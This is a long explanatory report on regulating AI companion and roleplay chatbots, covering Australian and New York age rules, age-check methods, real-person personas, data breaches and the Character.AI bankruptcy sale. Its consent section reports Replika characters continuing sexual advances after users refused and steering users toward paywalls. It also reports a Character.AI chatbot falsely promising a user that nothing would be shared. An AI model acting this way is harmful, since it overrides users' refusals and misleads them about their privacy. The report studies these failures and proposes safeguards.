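The maximum penalty is 5% of a company's global revenue, up from the A$109 million that the government first proposed. This is a bigger threat to Google than to a companion service. If the percentage is the only ceiling, Chai, which has revenue of about $100 million a year, would face a maximum of around $5 million, well below the maximum under the codes.

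Under the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the duty would start 12 months after royal assent, when the industry codes would be repealed. Parliament later amended the bill, but if that timetable survived, the codes will govern companion chatbots until about the end of 2027. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

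### New York: a chatbot without a character

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's chatbot law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for adult businesses, writes in *New York Restricts AI Chatbot Features for Minors Beginning January 1, 2027* (2026) that this can include roleplay tools and general-purpose chatbots. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else.

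The law applies to users who are physically in New York, wherever the company is. Until an operator has established that such a user is an adult, it must withhold twelve "unsafe" features. Its chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a human, living or feeling character, whether real or fictional
- imply a personal relationship, flatter the user, give personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- bring up the user's emotions beyond answering what the user asked
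- use personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago
- describe sexually explicit conduct
- promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or encourage secrecy and isolation
- put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.

(The remaining items concern deception about what the chatbot is, and let the state's Attorney General add similar features.)

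The ban on fictional human characters covers much more than erotica. Ansel, the lighthouse keeper, is a fictional human, so a service could not let a 16-year-old New Yorker roleplay knocking on his door in a storm, even though the scene isn't sexual. A general assistant can still help with homework without any of the twelve features, but a roleplay service would have almost nothing left to offer.

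In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reports that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's media, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said several of its categories were broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". "Flattery" is an obvious example, because a chatbot that tells a child her poem is good may or may not be flattering her.

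The statute protects a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. That definition alone would encourage operators not to ask users' ages, but the statute also requires them to use an approved method to determine that a user is not a covered minor. An operator that does no age checks therefore breaks the law even if all its users are adults. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to the same combination in an earlier version of the bill because it effectively requires an age check for every user.

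The approved methods come from another New York law, the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised social media feeds. Its rules take effect on 25 January 2027, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). The chatbot statute sets temporary requirements for the 24 days before that. Under these, a user's own statement about their age counts only if they say they are a minor. The operator must also offer at least two methods, one of which either works without a government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

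As the statute is worded, the requirement to offer a choice of methods ends once the permanent rules apply. Those rules generally allow a single method, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, though a platform that checks government documents must normally offer an alternative. The limits on data still apply, so an operator may use the information only to determine age and must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

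Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the statute, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy any algorithm it trained on unlawfully obtained data, so a roleplay service could lose its best model.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Companion services must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also regularly remind the user to take a break, and try to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly encouraging the user to have sex. The law doesn't require an age check, and a written love scene between two characters might not break it. Levy reports that in September 2026 California added a requirement for chatbot developers to assess risks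 to children and submit to independent audits.

### How a service can tell who is an adult

Self-declaration, such as typing a birth date, barely affects users' privacy and stops only children who answer honestly. eSafety calls relying on it alone "flawed and inadequate". Every other method is more accurate because it uses more information about the user or relies on a check someone else has already done.

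A passport or driving licence gives the most direct evidence of age, but a child may borrow a parent's, so services often ask for a matching selfie as well. The privacy risk is high because the document ties a legal name to an account for sexual chat. Deleting the document quickly reduces the risk, if the company and its contractors actually do it. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor handling age appeals may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users.

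Facial age estimation software guesses a person's age from a selfie or short video, without needing their name. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024, the best average error on visa photos was about three years. A program with that error will rarely confuse a 10-year-old with a 30-year-old, but it cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. To keep teenagers out, a service can require an estimated age of at least 25, but this also turns away many people in their early twenties.

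Age inference uses information already linked to the user. Andy Lulham of Verifymy, a company that sells age checks, described one version in Vielkind (2026), *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*. This version looks up where an email address has been used before, such as with a mortgage lender or utility company, without reading any emails. It works badly for an adult who uses a separate address for private matters, as a cautious roleplayer might.

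Other systems infer age from behaviour. OpenAI began doing this in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the times of day when an account is active. A service that used the chats themselves would have to analyse private writing, and roleplay would mislead it, since an adult may write as a student worried about exams.

Finally, a device or app store can pass on an age range that somebody entered when setting up the account. The service learns little else about the user. California's AB 1043 requires operating systems to provide such a signal, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026). The signal is wrong if the person who set up the account entered a false age, or if a child uses a parent's tablet.

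New York's rules limit how often an age-check method may mistake a minor for an adult, but don't specify which technology to use. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the figures.

| Age of the minor | Largest share a method may pass as adults |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% |
| 8–13 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

These figures are legal limits, and an accredited tester must measure each method against them every year. Nobody has to publish the results, so parents and researchers won't know how close a given service comes to the limit. Methods must also detect 98% of attempts to cheat, but KGI points out that this percentage means little unless people know which tricks the tester tried.

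The rules set no limit on how often age checks can wrongly turn adults away. Testers measure this error and users can appeal, but a company that wants to avoid trouble still has a reason to choose a method that rejects too many adults.

Suppose 900 adults and 100 minors try to enter a service whose age check passes 10% of the minors and wrongly blocks 5% of the adults. The service admits 855 adults and 10 minors, so about 1 in 87 of the people who get in is a minor. It turns away 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it blocks are adults.

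The service might offer everyone it rejects a different check with the same error rates. If the two checks make mistakes independently, only about 2 adults remain blocked, but 9 more minors get through, for a total of 19. KGI warns that, in this way, each method can meet the legal standard while the system as a whole performs much worse. New York tests methods one at a time.

### Where a check can attach

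A child needs several things to reach an adult chat, and a government can require a check at each of them.

| Place | What a check there can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The service's website or app | Decide which features each account can use | Borrowed accounts, VPNs and services that ignore the law |
| App store | Stop minors downloading apps rated for adults | Websites, and apps with too low a rating |
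| Search engine | Hide or filter links to adult services | Direct links from friends or forums |
| Hosting company | Check who rents a computer, or drop an unlawful service | Foreign hosts, and users whom the host never sees |
| Model-sharing platform | Limit who can download a model | Copies on other accounts and sites |
| Operating system | Tell apps that the user is a child | Programs that ignore the signal, and an adult's device |

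The service is the best place for an age check because it can tell users apart and turn off individual features. App stores and hosting companies can mostly only allow or refuse a whole product, but they are useful when a service won't check ages.

All of these checks work by withholding something the user still needs. A person who already has a model and a chat program on their own computer can get replies without an account, a download or an internet connection. Only the operating system is still involved, and it would have to recognise the model, even though anyone can rename or convert the weights. The chat program may also be free software, which lets users delete an age check from its code.

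McConvey (2026) reports in *Device-level child safety controls to be legislated in UK as deadline expires* that Britain plans to legislate for controls on devices. Such controls could keep a young child from installing a chat program on a phone that a parent has set up. They would be much less likely to stop a 16-year-old who chooses the software on their own gaming computer.

New York's law doesn't cover people who run a model only for themselves, because it defines a covered user as someone who isn't acting as the operator, and these people are their own operators. Publishing weights probably doesn't make someone an operator, because a file can't hold a conversation. But individuals can be operators, so a hobbyist who lets other people chat with a model running at home has the same duties as a company. The law would have covered the busy servers that UpGuard found if any of their users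 were in New York.

### Do age rules push people towards self-hosting?

Age checks give people a reason to self-host, since an adult can then avoid showing a passport to a sex chat service and a teenager can avoid the check altogether. PygmalionAI's early history also suggests that some roleplayers will build their own model when a service stops giving them what they want. But those roleplayers were reacting to Character.AI's filter, which applied to everyone, whereas adults who pass an age check can still use the service for sexual roleplay.

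Nobody appears to have measured how many people began self-hosting because of an age rule. The nearest evidence concerns pornography sites. In 2025, David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in American states before and after age verification laws. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, searches for a large noncompliant site rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The search data doesn't show people's ages or what they did next, but the pattern suggests that many looked for ways to avoid the age checks.

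Companies have also withdrawn from Australia. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, blocked Australians from its sites in response to the codes, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites*. Chub AI had already left. These withdrawals give customers a reason to move elsewhere, but they don't show where the customers went.

Self-hosting takes a fairly good computer and some patience, so for most people it will be the last resort, after a VPN and the many companion services that ignore the rules. The growth in applications built on uncensored models isn't evidence of an effect from age rules either, since it began before the Australian or New York rules applied to chatbots.

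That could change if regulators close the easier routes. The people who then switched would include adults with strong privacy concerns and determined teenagers, and the teenagers would have no filter or crisis information. A platform such as Hugging Face could test whether people switched by comparing downloads of roleplay models from Australia with those from similar countries before and after March 2026. It would need to account for VPNs, which would make some Australian downloads appear to come from other countries.

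### Privacy and the alternative of a child flag

EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, suggested a way to reduce the data that New York's social media rules would require. Platforms would turn off the restricted features for everyone and check age only when a user asked to turn them on. The chatbot law permits this arrangement. A person who wants help with a spreadsheet could skip the age check, but the many adults who like an assistant that remembers past conversations would have to prove their age. Anyone who wants erotic roleplay would need the check anyway.

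The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes checking every user's age. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are reusing a method that failed on social media and that inconveniences adults and reduces their privacy. Ambrose wants Congress to require operating systems to offer a "child flag", which a parent can switch on when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged devices.

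Under the proposal, parents set the flag once, no company collects passports or face scans, and adults notice no change. For the invented service, it would cut the number of wrongly blocked adults from 45 to about zero. But anyone without a flag counts as an adult, so if parents had flagged the devices of only half of the 100 minors, the other 50 would get in. To do as well as the 10% check, parents would have to flag the devices of 90 of the 100.

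In Australia, Apple's age ratings depended on parental controls, so they did nothing for children whose parents had not used them. Those children may also be the least supervised. A service could still combine a flag with a check by accepting the flag as proof that a user is a child and reserving its more intrusive checks for people who ask for adult features.

### Free speech and the Paxton ruling

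The US Supreme Court settled part of the constitutional question in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. A Texas law required websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The industry group challenging the law argued that it burdened adults' access to lawful speech based on that speech's content, and that Texas therefore had to pass the strictest constitutional test and show that no less restrictive method would work.

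The court disagreed and upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states' power to keep such material from children includes requiring proof of age. He considered the burden on adults incidental, so he applied a milder test, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought Texas's aim was legitimate and that the law might pass even the strict test. But she argued that a state should have to show that it could not protect children equally well while interfering less with adults.

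The ruling makes it much easier to defend an age check for a companion service that mainly sells erotica. It is less helpful for the rest of New York's law, because a fictional lighthouse keeper, a compliment or an opinion about a film is not obscene, even for children. Roleplay is also fairly close to a game, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the state could not create a new category of forbidden speech just for children.

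New York could argue that it regulates how a product behaves, not which ideas children may read. Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech is also unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined at that early stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. If a court struck down the ban on fictional characters, the ban on sexual content would survive under the statute's severability clause.

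The argument in Australia is mostly political, because the constitution protects political communication but contains no general right to free speech. McGuirk reports that the US ambassador, David Brat, said the new law's "vaguely defined" harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. This could happen to adult fiction, since a company that can satisfy the codes by blocking all sexual text may find that cheaper than checking ages. The government can answer that this is the company's choice, and that adults can still find another service that checks ages.

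### Adult modes from the large AI companies

Few large companies have made that choice. OpenAI has repeatedly postponed ChatGPT's adult mode, and Character.AI still bans explicit chats. xAI has been more permissive. In July 2025 it gave its Grok app a flirtatious anime companion that would hold sexual conversations without a serious age check. Apple's store rated the app as suitable from age 12 at the time.

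New York's law may make companies more willing to allow erotica on general chatbots. From January, a company that wants to keep its chatbot's personality and memory will have to find out which of its New York users are adults. Once it has paid for those checks and persuaded users to complete them, allowing erotica for verified adults costs little more. The company would still risk its reputation and have to build a filter that separates lawful scenes from sexual material about minors.

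An adult mode in a mainstream chatbot would probably attract many people who now use uncensored models only because they can't get adult scenes from other models. It would suit people who mainly want privacy much less, because they would have to prove their age and their stories would be stored on a company's servers.

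## Consent of the people depicted and the people chatting

In July 2025 a federal judge in Boston sentenced James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, to nine years in prison for stalking women he knew and possessing child sexual abuse material. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted, among other things, making at least three chatbots that impersonated one of the women. He made them on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024, using her name, picture, and personal and professional details. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real home address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

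Florence used services such as CrushOn.ai and Janitor AI, according to The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025). These services let users write their own characters and direct how the characters respond, including in explicit chats.

The chatbots were a small part of a long harassment campaign. Florence used at least 30 accounts to harass or impersonate this woman, and posted her name, pictures or personal details on at least 15 websites. Strangers sent her dozens of distressing messages or called her. The agreed facts do not show which of these contacts the chatbots prompted, and do not mention anyone coming to her home.

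Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking, each carrying up to five years in prison, and one count of possessing child pornography, carrying up to 20, according to *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. A later release from the same office, *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, describes hacking, thousands of fake explicit pictures and more than a dozen victims, so his nine-year sentence is little guide to how a court would punish someone who had made only the chatbots.

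### What a text persona adds to harassment

Florence had also impersonated the woman without AI, posting a personal ad on Craigslist in 2017 that looked as if she had written it. To keep up the pretence, a harasser has to answer each reply himself, whereas a chatbot can answer many strangers at once, even while he is asleep or at work.

Given a name, a job and a few invented preferences, the model will also generate new opinions, memories and invitations in the woman's voice. Even the person who wrote the character won't know everything users have read about her in the model's replies.

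The woman depicted knows even less, because conversations with a chatbot are private. She can search for an ad or a fake photograph and report it, but she may first hear of the persona when a stranger contacts her. Someone can make a persona of her without a photograph, using only her employer's web page and an address.

Visitors to a chatbot site generally know they are talking to software, so some may not take an invitation seriously. But the address is real, and a visitor might assume the woman made the chatbot herself.

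A service could fairly easily prevent the most dangerous part of this by scanning character cards and replies for street addresses and phone numbers, most of which software can recognise. Fiction rarely needs a working phone number, so blocking them would do little harm to the roleplay. The service also needs a way for people without an account to report a persona, and someone to act on the report. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) reported a character described as a paedophile to the company and found it still online several months later.

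Most people who make personas of real people probably mean no harm. One character in the same study casts a real K-pop singer as the user's flirtatious boss, and users had exchanged more than 25 million messages with it. Fans have long written stories about celebrities, and a fan who imagines a romance at home does the singer little damage. Offering the persona to millions of people is harder to defend if he never agreed to it. A persona of a private person can do more harm than one of a star, because strangers know nothing else about her that would contradict the chatbot.

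### Which laws reach a persona

Several rules in American law might apply to a sexual persona based on a real person, but most were written for other problems.

| Law | What it covers | Does it reach a text persona? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal stalking law | Repeated conduct, meant to harass or intimidate, that causes or could be expected to cause substantial emotional distress | Yes, if prosecutors can prove the intent and the pattern |
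| Online impersonation laws, such as California's | Credibly posing as a real person in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud | Doubtful if visitors know they are talking to software |
| Likeness rights, which vary by state | Mainly commercial use of a person's name, voice or picture | Perhaps, against a service that profits from the persona |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishing real or fake intimate images without consent | No, though it could cover a nude picture attached to the character |

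Prosecutors charged Florence under the stalking law, which suits this kind of case because it depends on a person's conduct and intent, not the medium. It would be much harder to use against somebody who made a single explicit persona of a colleague and claimed it was a joke. If the maker earned nothing and attached no nude picture, the other three laws might not help the colleague either. She could sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and she would first have to find out who made the persona.

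The gap also affects how quickly she can get the persona removed. Under the Take It Down Act, platforms that host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. For a text persona, she depends on the platform's own rules, some of which are broader than the law. Hugging Face, for example, prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent, and doesn't limit the rule to images.

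Extending the intimate-image law to all sexual writing about real people would also cover memoirs, satire and ordinary gossip, and American courts would probably strike it down. A narrower rule could apply to publishing an interactive persona of a private person without that person's permission. It would not affect books or private fantasies, and it would give someone in this woman's position a right to quick removal without having to prove a stalking campaign.

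### Sexual advances that users did not want

The person chatting can also receive sexual messages they did not consent to. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied complaints about the companion app Replika. Its developer, Luka, marketed it as "a companion who cares" and listed it in app stores under health and fitness.

The researchers collected 154,315 English reviews from the Google Play Store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. After dropping very short and long reviews, they kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. An OpenAI model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and the researchers checked each one and kept 800.

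That is 2.3% of the negative reviews, but it doesn't show how many users had this experience. Most people never write a review, and the researchers didn't check how many complaints the model had missed across the full set. They also dropped long reviews to save money, which probably removed some of the most detailed accounts.

The 800 reviews are more useful for showing what went wrong. In 177, the character persisted with sexual behaviour the user found inappropriate, often after a clear refusal. In 106, it sent unwanted sexual pictures or asked for the user's own photos. In 79, the sexual behaviour began early in the conversation. Another 317 were too short to classify, and some fell into several groups.

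Replika had safeguards against unwanted sexual messages, but in 85 reviews users described them failing. Users could vote a reply down, tell the character to stop, or choose a relationship such as friend, mentor or sibling. One user chose "brother" to avoid flirting, but the character flirted anyway. Others had paid for the "romantic partner" setting and still found the character far more sexual than they wanted. Choosing romance indicated something about what they would welcome, but it was not consent to everything.

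Some of this looks more like a sales technique than a fault in the model. In 93 reviews, users complained that the character turned romantic or sexual and the app then asked them to pay. One user reported being offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message because the character had "missed" the user. The evidence is users' own accounts, but a language model can't ask for payment through a paywall unless the company has built one into the app.

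The timing of the complaints also suggests that the company's decisions played a part. By August 2021, Luka was using its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that this less constrained model may have contributed to a rise in complaints, though they could not test this. Complaints rose again around September 2022, when characters began sending selfies. They peaked that December, at just under 3% of the month's reviews, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male characters. (The study's text gives the peak as December 2023, but its data end two months earlier.) The peak came just before the press began covering the subject, so news coverage doesn't explain it.

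In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' data. Luka, Replika's developer, then restricted erotic roleplay, and complaints of harassment fell sharply. The restriction also took the feature away from adults who had chosen it, many of whom objected.

### Too much and too little sexual content

Kieserman and colleagues found both complaints on Character.AI. Between April and August 2025, they collected the descriptions of 5.76 million characters. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts by people who used the service or similar ones.

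| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

The descriptions record what their authors wanted. The researchers did not chat with the characters, so they could not say how often a violent description led to a violent reply.

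A small group of Reddit users complained that characters turned sexual too easily, even in family scenes, where some found it disturbing. One user had received a description of coercive sex and warned other survivors before sharing it. Another wanted a slower love story and complained that a character had proposed after a single compliment.

Many more users complained of the opposite problem. Character.AI's filters cut replies off halfway, and one user reported that they had begun to block even cuddling and kissing. Another said that characters could still insult people for their gender or disabilities. Users also said the filters made characters duller and more forgetful, and some shared ways to bypass the filters.

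The researchers did not count the two kinds of complaint, and keen roleplayers on Reddit are not typical users. They also differ greatly from people who downloaded Replika hoping for a supportive friend, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A romantic reply that a roleplayer has spent an hour building towards may be intrusive to someone who wanted to talk about their day.

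A single level of filtering can't satisfy both the person who wants the filtered content and the person who doesn't. Strict filters may push the first towards less regulated services, as Kieserman and colleagues warn, while loose filters leave the second to avoid the content on their own.

### Withdrawing consent

A character's agreement is part of the story, so it doesn't give anyone permission. Whether Ansel, the lighthouse keeper, welcomes a kiss depends on his character card, the conversation and the model's training, and a user who dislikes his answer can generate another. The user's agreement is different because she can decide what she wants to read and change her mind at any point.

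Namvarpour and colleagues recommend designing companions around affirmative consent, which means waiting for the user to agree instead of continuing until the user objects. In a chat, a character would not start a sexual scene until the user had asked for one or turned on sexual content.

Suppose the user wants a ghost story, but Ansel starts flirting while her character dries her boots. She writes that her character steps back and says no. The model processes this as another line of the story. In much romantic fiction, a suitor persists after a first refusal, so a model that has learned from such fiction may have Ansel persist too. This could plausibly explain why some Replika users' refusals had no effect, although their reviews can't confirm it.

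A stop word works better if the chat software handles it rather than the model. The software can check each message for the word before sending it to the model and, if it finds the word, halt the scene and reply outside the story. It should also delete the unwanted passage from the conversation so that the model does not continue from it.

By default, ordinary words such as "stop" should also pause the story. This will cause some false alarms, such as when a character shouts at a boat to stop, but the user can resume with one click. An adult who wants scenes in which a character resists can switch to a safe word that wouldn't come up in the dialogue.

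Enforcing a user's settings also takes more than an instruction to the model. If a user has turned romance off, an output filter can discard a flirtatious reply and have the model write another. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are flirtatious and the filter misses one in twenty of them. Users would see an unwanted reply 0.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one in 100 replies is about 39%. Even with a good filter, users therefore need a way to stop the scene.

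Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, and adding tags and content warnings like those on AO3. They admit that readers may overlook warnings and that it is unclear how well warnings prevent harm. Tags are also less reliable on characters than on finished stories, because the chat hasn't been written yet and the tag describes only what the character's author intended. A service could make tags more reliable by enforcing them with its output filter, for example by rejecting violent replies from a character tagged as romance without violence.

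When a user withdraws consent with a stop word, the company could label the reply that led to it as a failure, whereas Chai's first label counted such objections as engagement. This change would take almost no effort and would train the company's scorer to rate such replies lower.

### Fiction about non-consent

Many of the popular characters on Character.AI are dangerous men, such as kidnappers, bullies and mafia bosses, and when a description involves violence, the character is usually violent towards the user. Kieserman and colleagues note that romance novels and fan fiction use the same plots. An adult who opens a clearly labelled story about a captive has agreed to read it, even though the captive in the story has not consented. In the Replika reviews, by contrast, users did not want the interactions, although the characters were eager.

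A filter that looks for refusal or force in the text would block the first of these but miss much of the second. To protect users, a service has to know what each person has chosen, which it can't tell from the scene alone.

Some objections to this kind of fiction are reasonable. One character's description says that he abuses the user and doesn't love her, and that she has found a way to change his mind. Someone in an abusive relationship could take the wrong lesson from that. Novels have similar plots, but unlike a novel, a chat can go on for months and adapt to whatever keeps the reader interested. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether chatbots amplify such ideas, make them seem normal or reflect existing tastes. This uncertainty is a good reason to study the question, but a weak reason to block adults from stories they could buy in a bookshop.

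Choice also means less when people feel unable to stop. Some of the Reddit users posted screenshots showing 19 hours or more on Character.AI in a day. One, who averaged almost seven hours, had hoped the app would cure their loneliness but found that it made them lonelier. Another was grateful that the chats had drawn them away from more harmful addictions. The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so these accounts don't show how common the problem is. Letting users set their own time limits would respect their earlier decision, provided the character doesn't plead with them to ignore the limit.

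### The Muah.AI breach

A user who is happy with a chat may still not want anyone else to read it. In September 2024 a hacker broke into Muah.AI, a site that offered "uncensored" AI partners. The breach exposed 1.9 million email addresses and users' prompts, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked. Many prompts were highly sexual, and many described the sexual exploitation of children.

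Have I Been Pwned describes the prompts as requests for images. 404 Media, whose reporters saw the data, describes them as instructions for chatbots in *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*. The two descriptions may refer to different parts of the database. The prompts were linked to email addresses, many of which seemed to be personal accounts with users' real names.

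The hacker told 404 Media that the site was "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together", and that it had not taken long to find weaknesses. Freely available models and software let a small company open such a site quickly, even if nobody there knows how to secure it.

Muah.AI had assured users that their communications were encrypted, according to the Deccan Herald. Encryption protects messages on their way to a company, but the computer running the model has to process readable text. If the company keeps a readable copy, or stores the key with the data, someone who breaks in can read it too. The newspaper also reports a claim on social media that criminals were using the data for extortion, which is weak evidence, though the data would be well suited to extortion.

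The breach exposed both people with lawful fantasies and people who had asked for child abuse scenarios. Police might be interested in the second group's prompts, but publishing a stolen database is a bad way to investigate because it harms everyone in it, and an email address alone doesn't prove who typed a prompt. Have I Been Pwned treats the breach as sensitive, so only the owner of an address can find out through the site whether it was included.

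Similar sites have leaked data since. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* describes an April 2026 leak that exposed over 100,000 users, and its *Cuties AI Data Breach* describes another that exposed 144,000 email addresses along with the prompts for adult images.

### The sale of Character.AI

Users can also lose control of their chats without anyone breaking the law. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked the court to let it sell or license all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included its users' conversations.

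The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, told the court that Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the office found the company's privacy policy "ambiguous", though it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. The office's filing also quotes a chatbot telling a user that it would share nothing without permission. Users could hardly be expected to know that the model generated this promise like any other line of dialogue and has no control over what the company does with its database.

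*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that state attorneys general went further and argued that the company had promised users it would never sell their data. According to the law firm White and Williams, US bankruptcy law requires a report from a consumer privacy ombudsman only in certain sales of personally identifiable information, generally when the company had told customers it would not pass their information on. A company that promised less can therefore face less scrutiny. The legal definition of this information also centres on details such as names, addresses and card numbers, so it suits a shop's customer list better than years of intimate chats with a fictional character.

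The states asked for nine conditions on any transfer of data, but Character.AI's 48-page standard sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for its app and user data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was incorporated the day before. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. By then 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

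Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Its bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash portion as $24.7 million. Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI hopes to complete both sales by the end of the month.

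Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the new owner will run the service, and that accounts and chat histories are moving so that people can continue their conversations. It also says the buyer will receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18.

The users agreed to confide in a different company, even if a buyer who wants to keep customers has a reason to protect their chats. One option is for the old company to transfer each person's history only after that person has logged in and accepted, and to delete the rest. Active users could then keep stories they had spent years on and would be upset to lose, and an investment firm would not get the chats of people who had forgotten their accounts. The buyer would probably pay less, which would leave less for the company's creditors.

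The company can exclude only the minors it has identified, so the transferred data will include records from any child who gave a false age and went undetected.

It also doesn't settle what happens to the models, which are part of the sale. Character.AI says in its documentation that it trains on users' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, and that people can sometimes recover personal information from a model. The states asked the judge to exclude both certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy algorithms built on data they should not have used. In one case from 2022, the company now called WW International had collected information from children under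 13 through a weight-loss programme.

Destroying every model would be drastic, since it could close the service for adults whose data the company had used properly. A more selective approach may be possible because, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Lucy Thomson, whom the US Trustee appointed as privacy ombudsman on 18 November, would be well placed to examine those records, although three weeks is little time to do it.

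### Self-hosting as a privacy protection

Running a model at home avoids most of these problems. There is no central database for a hacker to steal or a bankruptcy court to sell. Users can permanently erase a conversation by deleting it and its backups. An attack on a home computer exposes one household, while the attack on Muah.AI exposed almost two million email addresses.

The protection depends on running both the chat program and the model on the user's own computer. Many chat programs run locally but send each message to a model elsewhere, and whoever runs that model can read it. Renting a computer to run the model also puts the text on someone else's hardware. Home users can expose their chats by mistake, as the owners of the exposed servers UpGuard found did. For many people, the person most likely to read their chats without permission is a partner or parent who shares the computer.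 A locked account and an encrypted disk then matter more than where the model runs.

Someone who can't self-host would benefit from a service that stores less. The service could keep conversations only on the user's device and delete its own copy after each reply. Users would still need some trust in the service, because it would have access to the text while generating each reply, but a later thief or buyer would find very little. The service couldn't investigate old chats when somebody reported abuse, so it might reasonably keep the few passages its filters had flagged as serious.

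Self-hosting has mixed effects for people depicted without their consent. A persona that stays on one person's computer cannot give strangers the address of the woman it depicts, which was the most dangerous thing Florence's chatbots did. But she will probably never learn that the persona exists, and if its owner later publishes the card or sends it to friends, no single company will be able to remove every copy.
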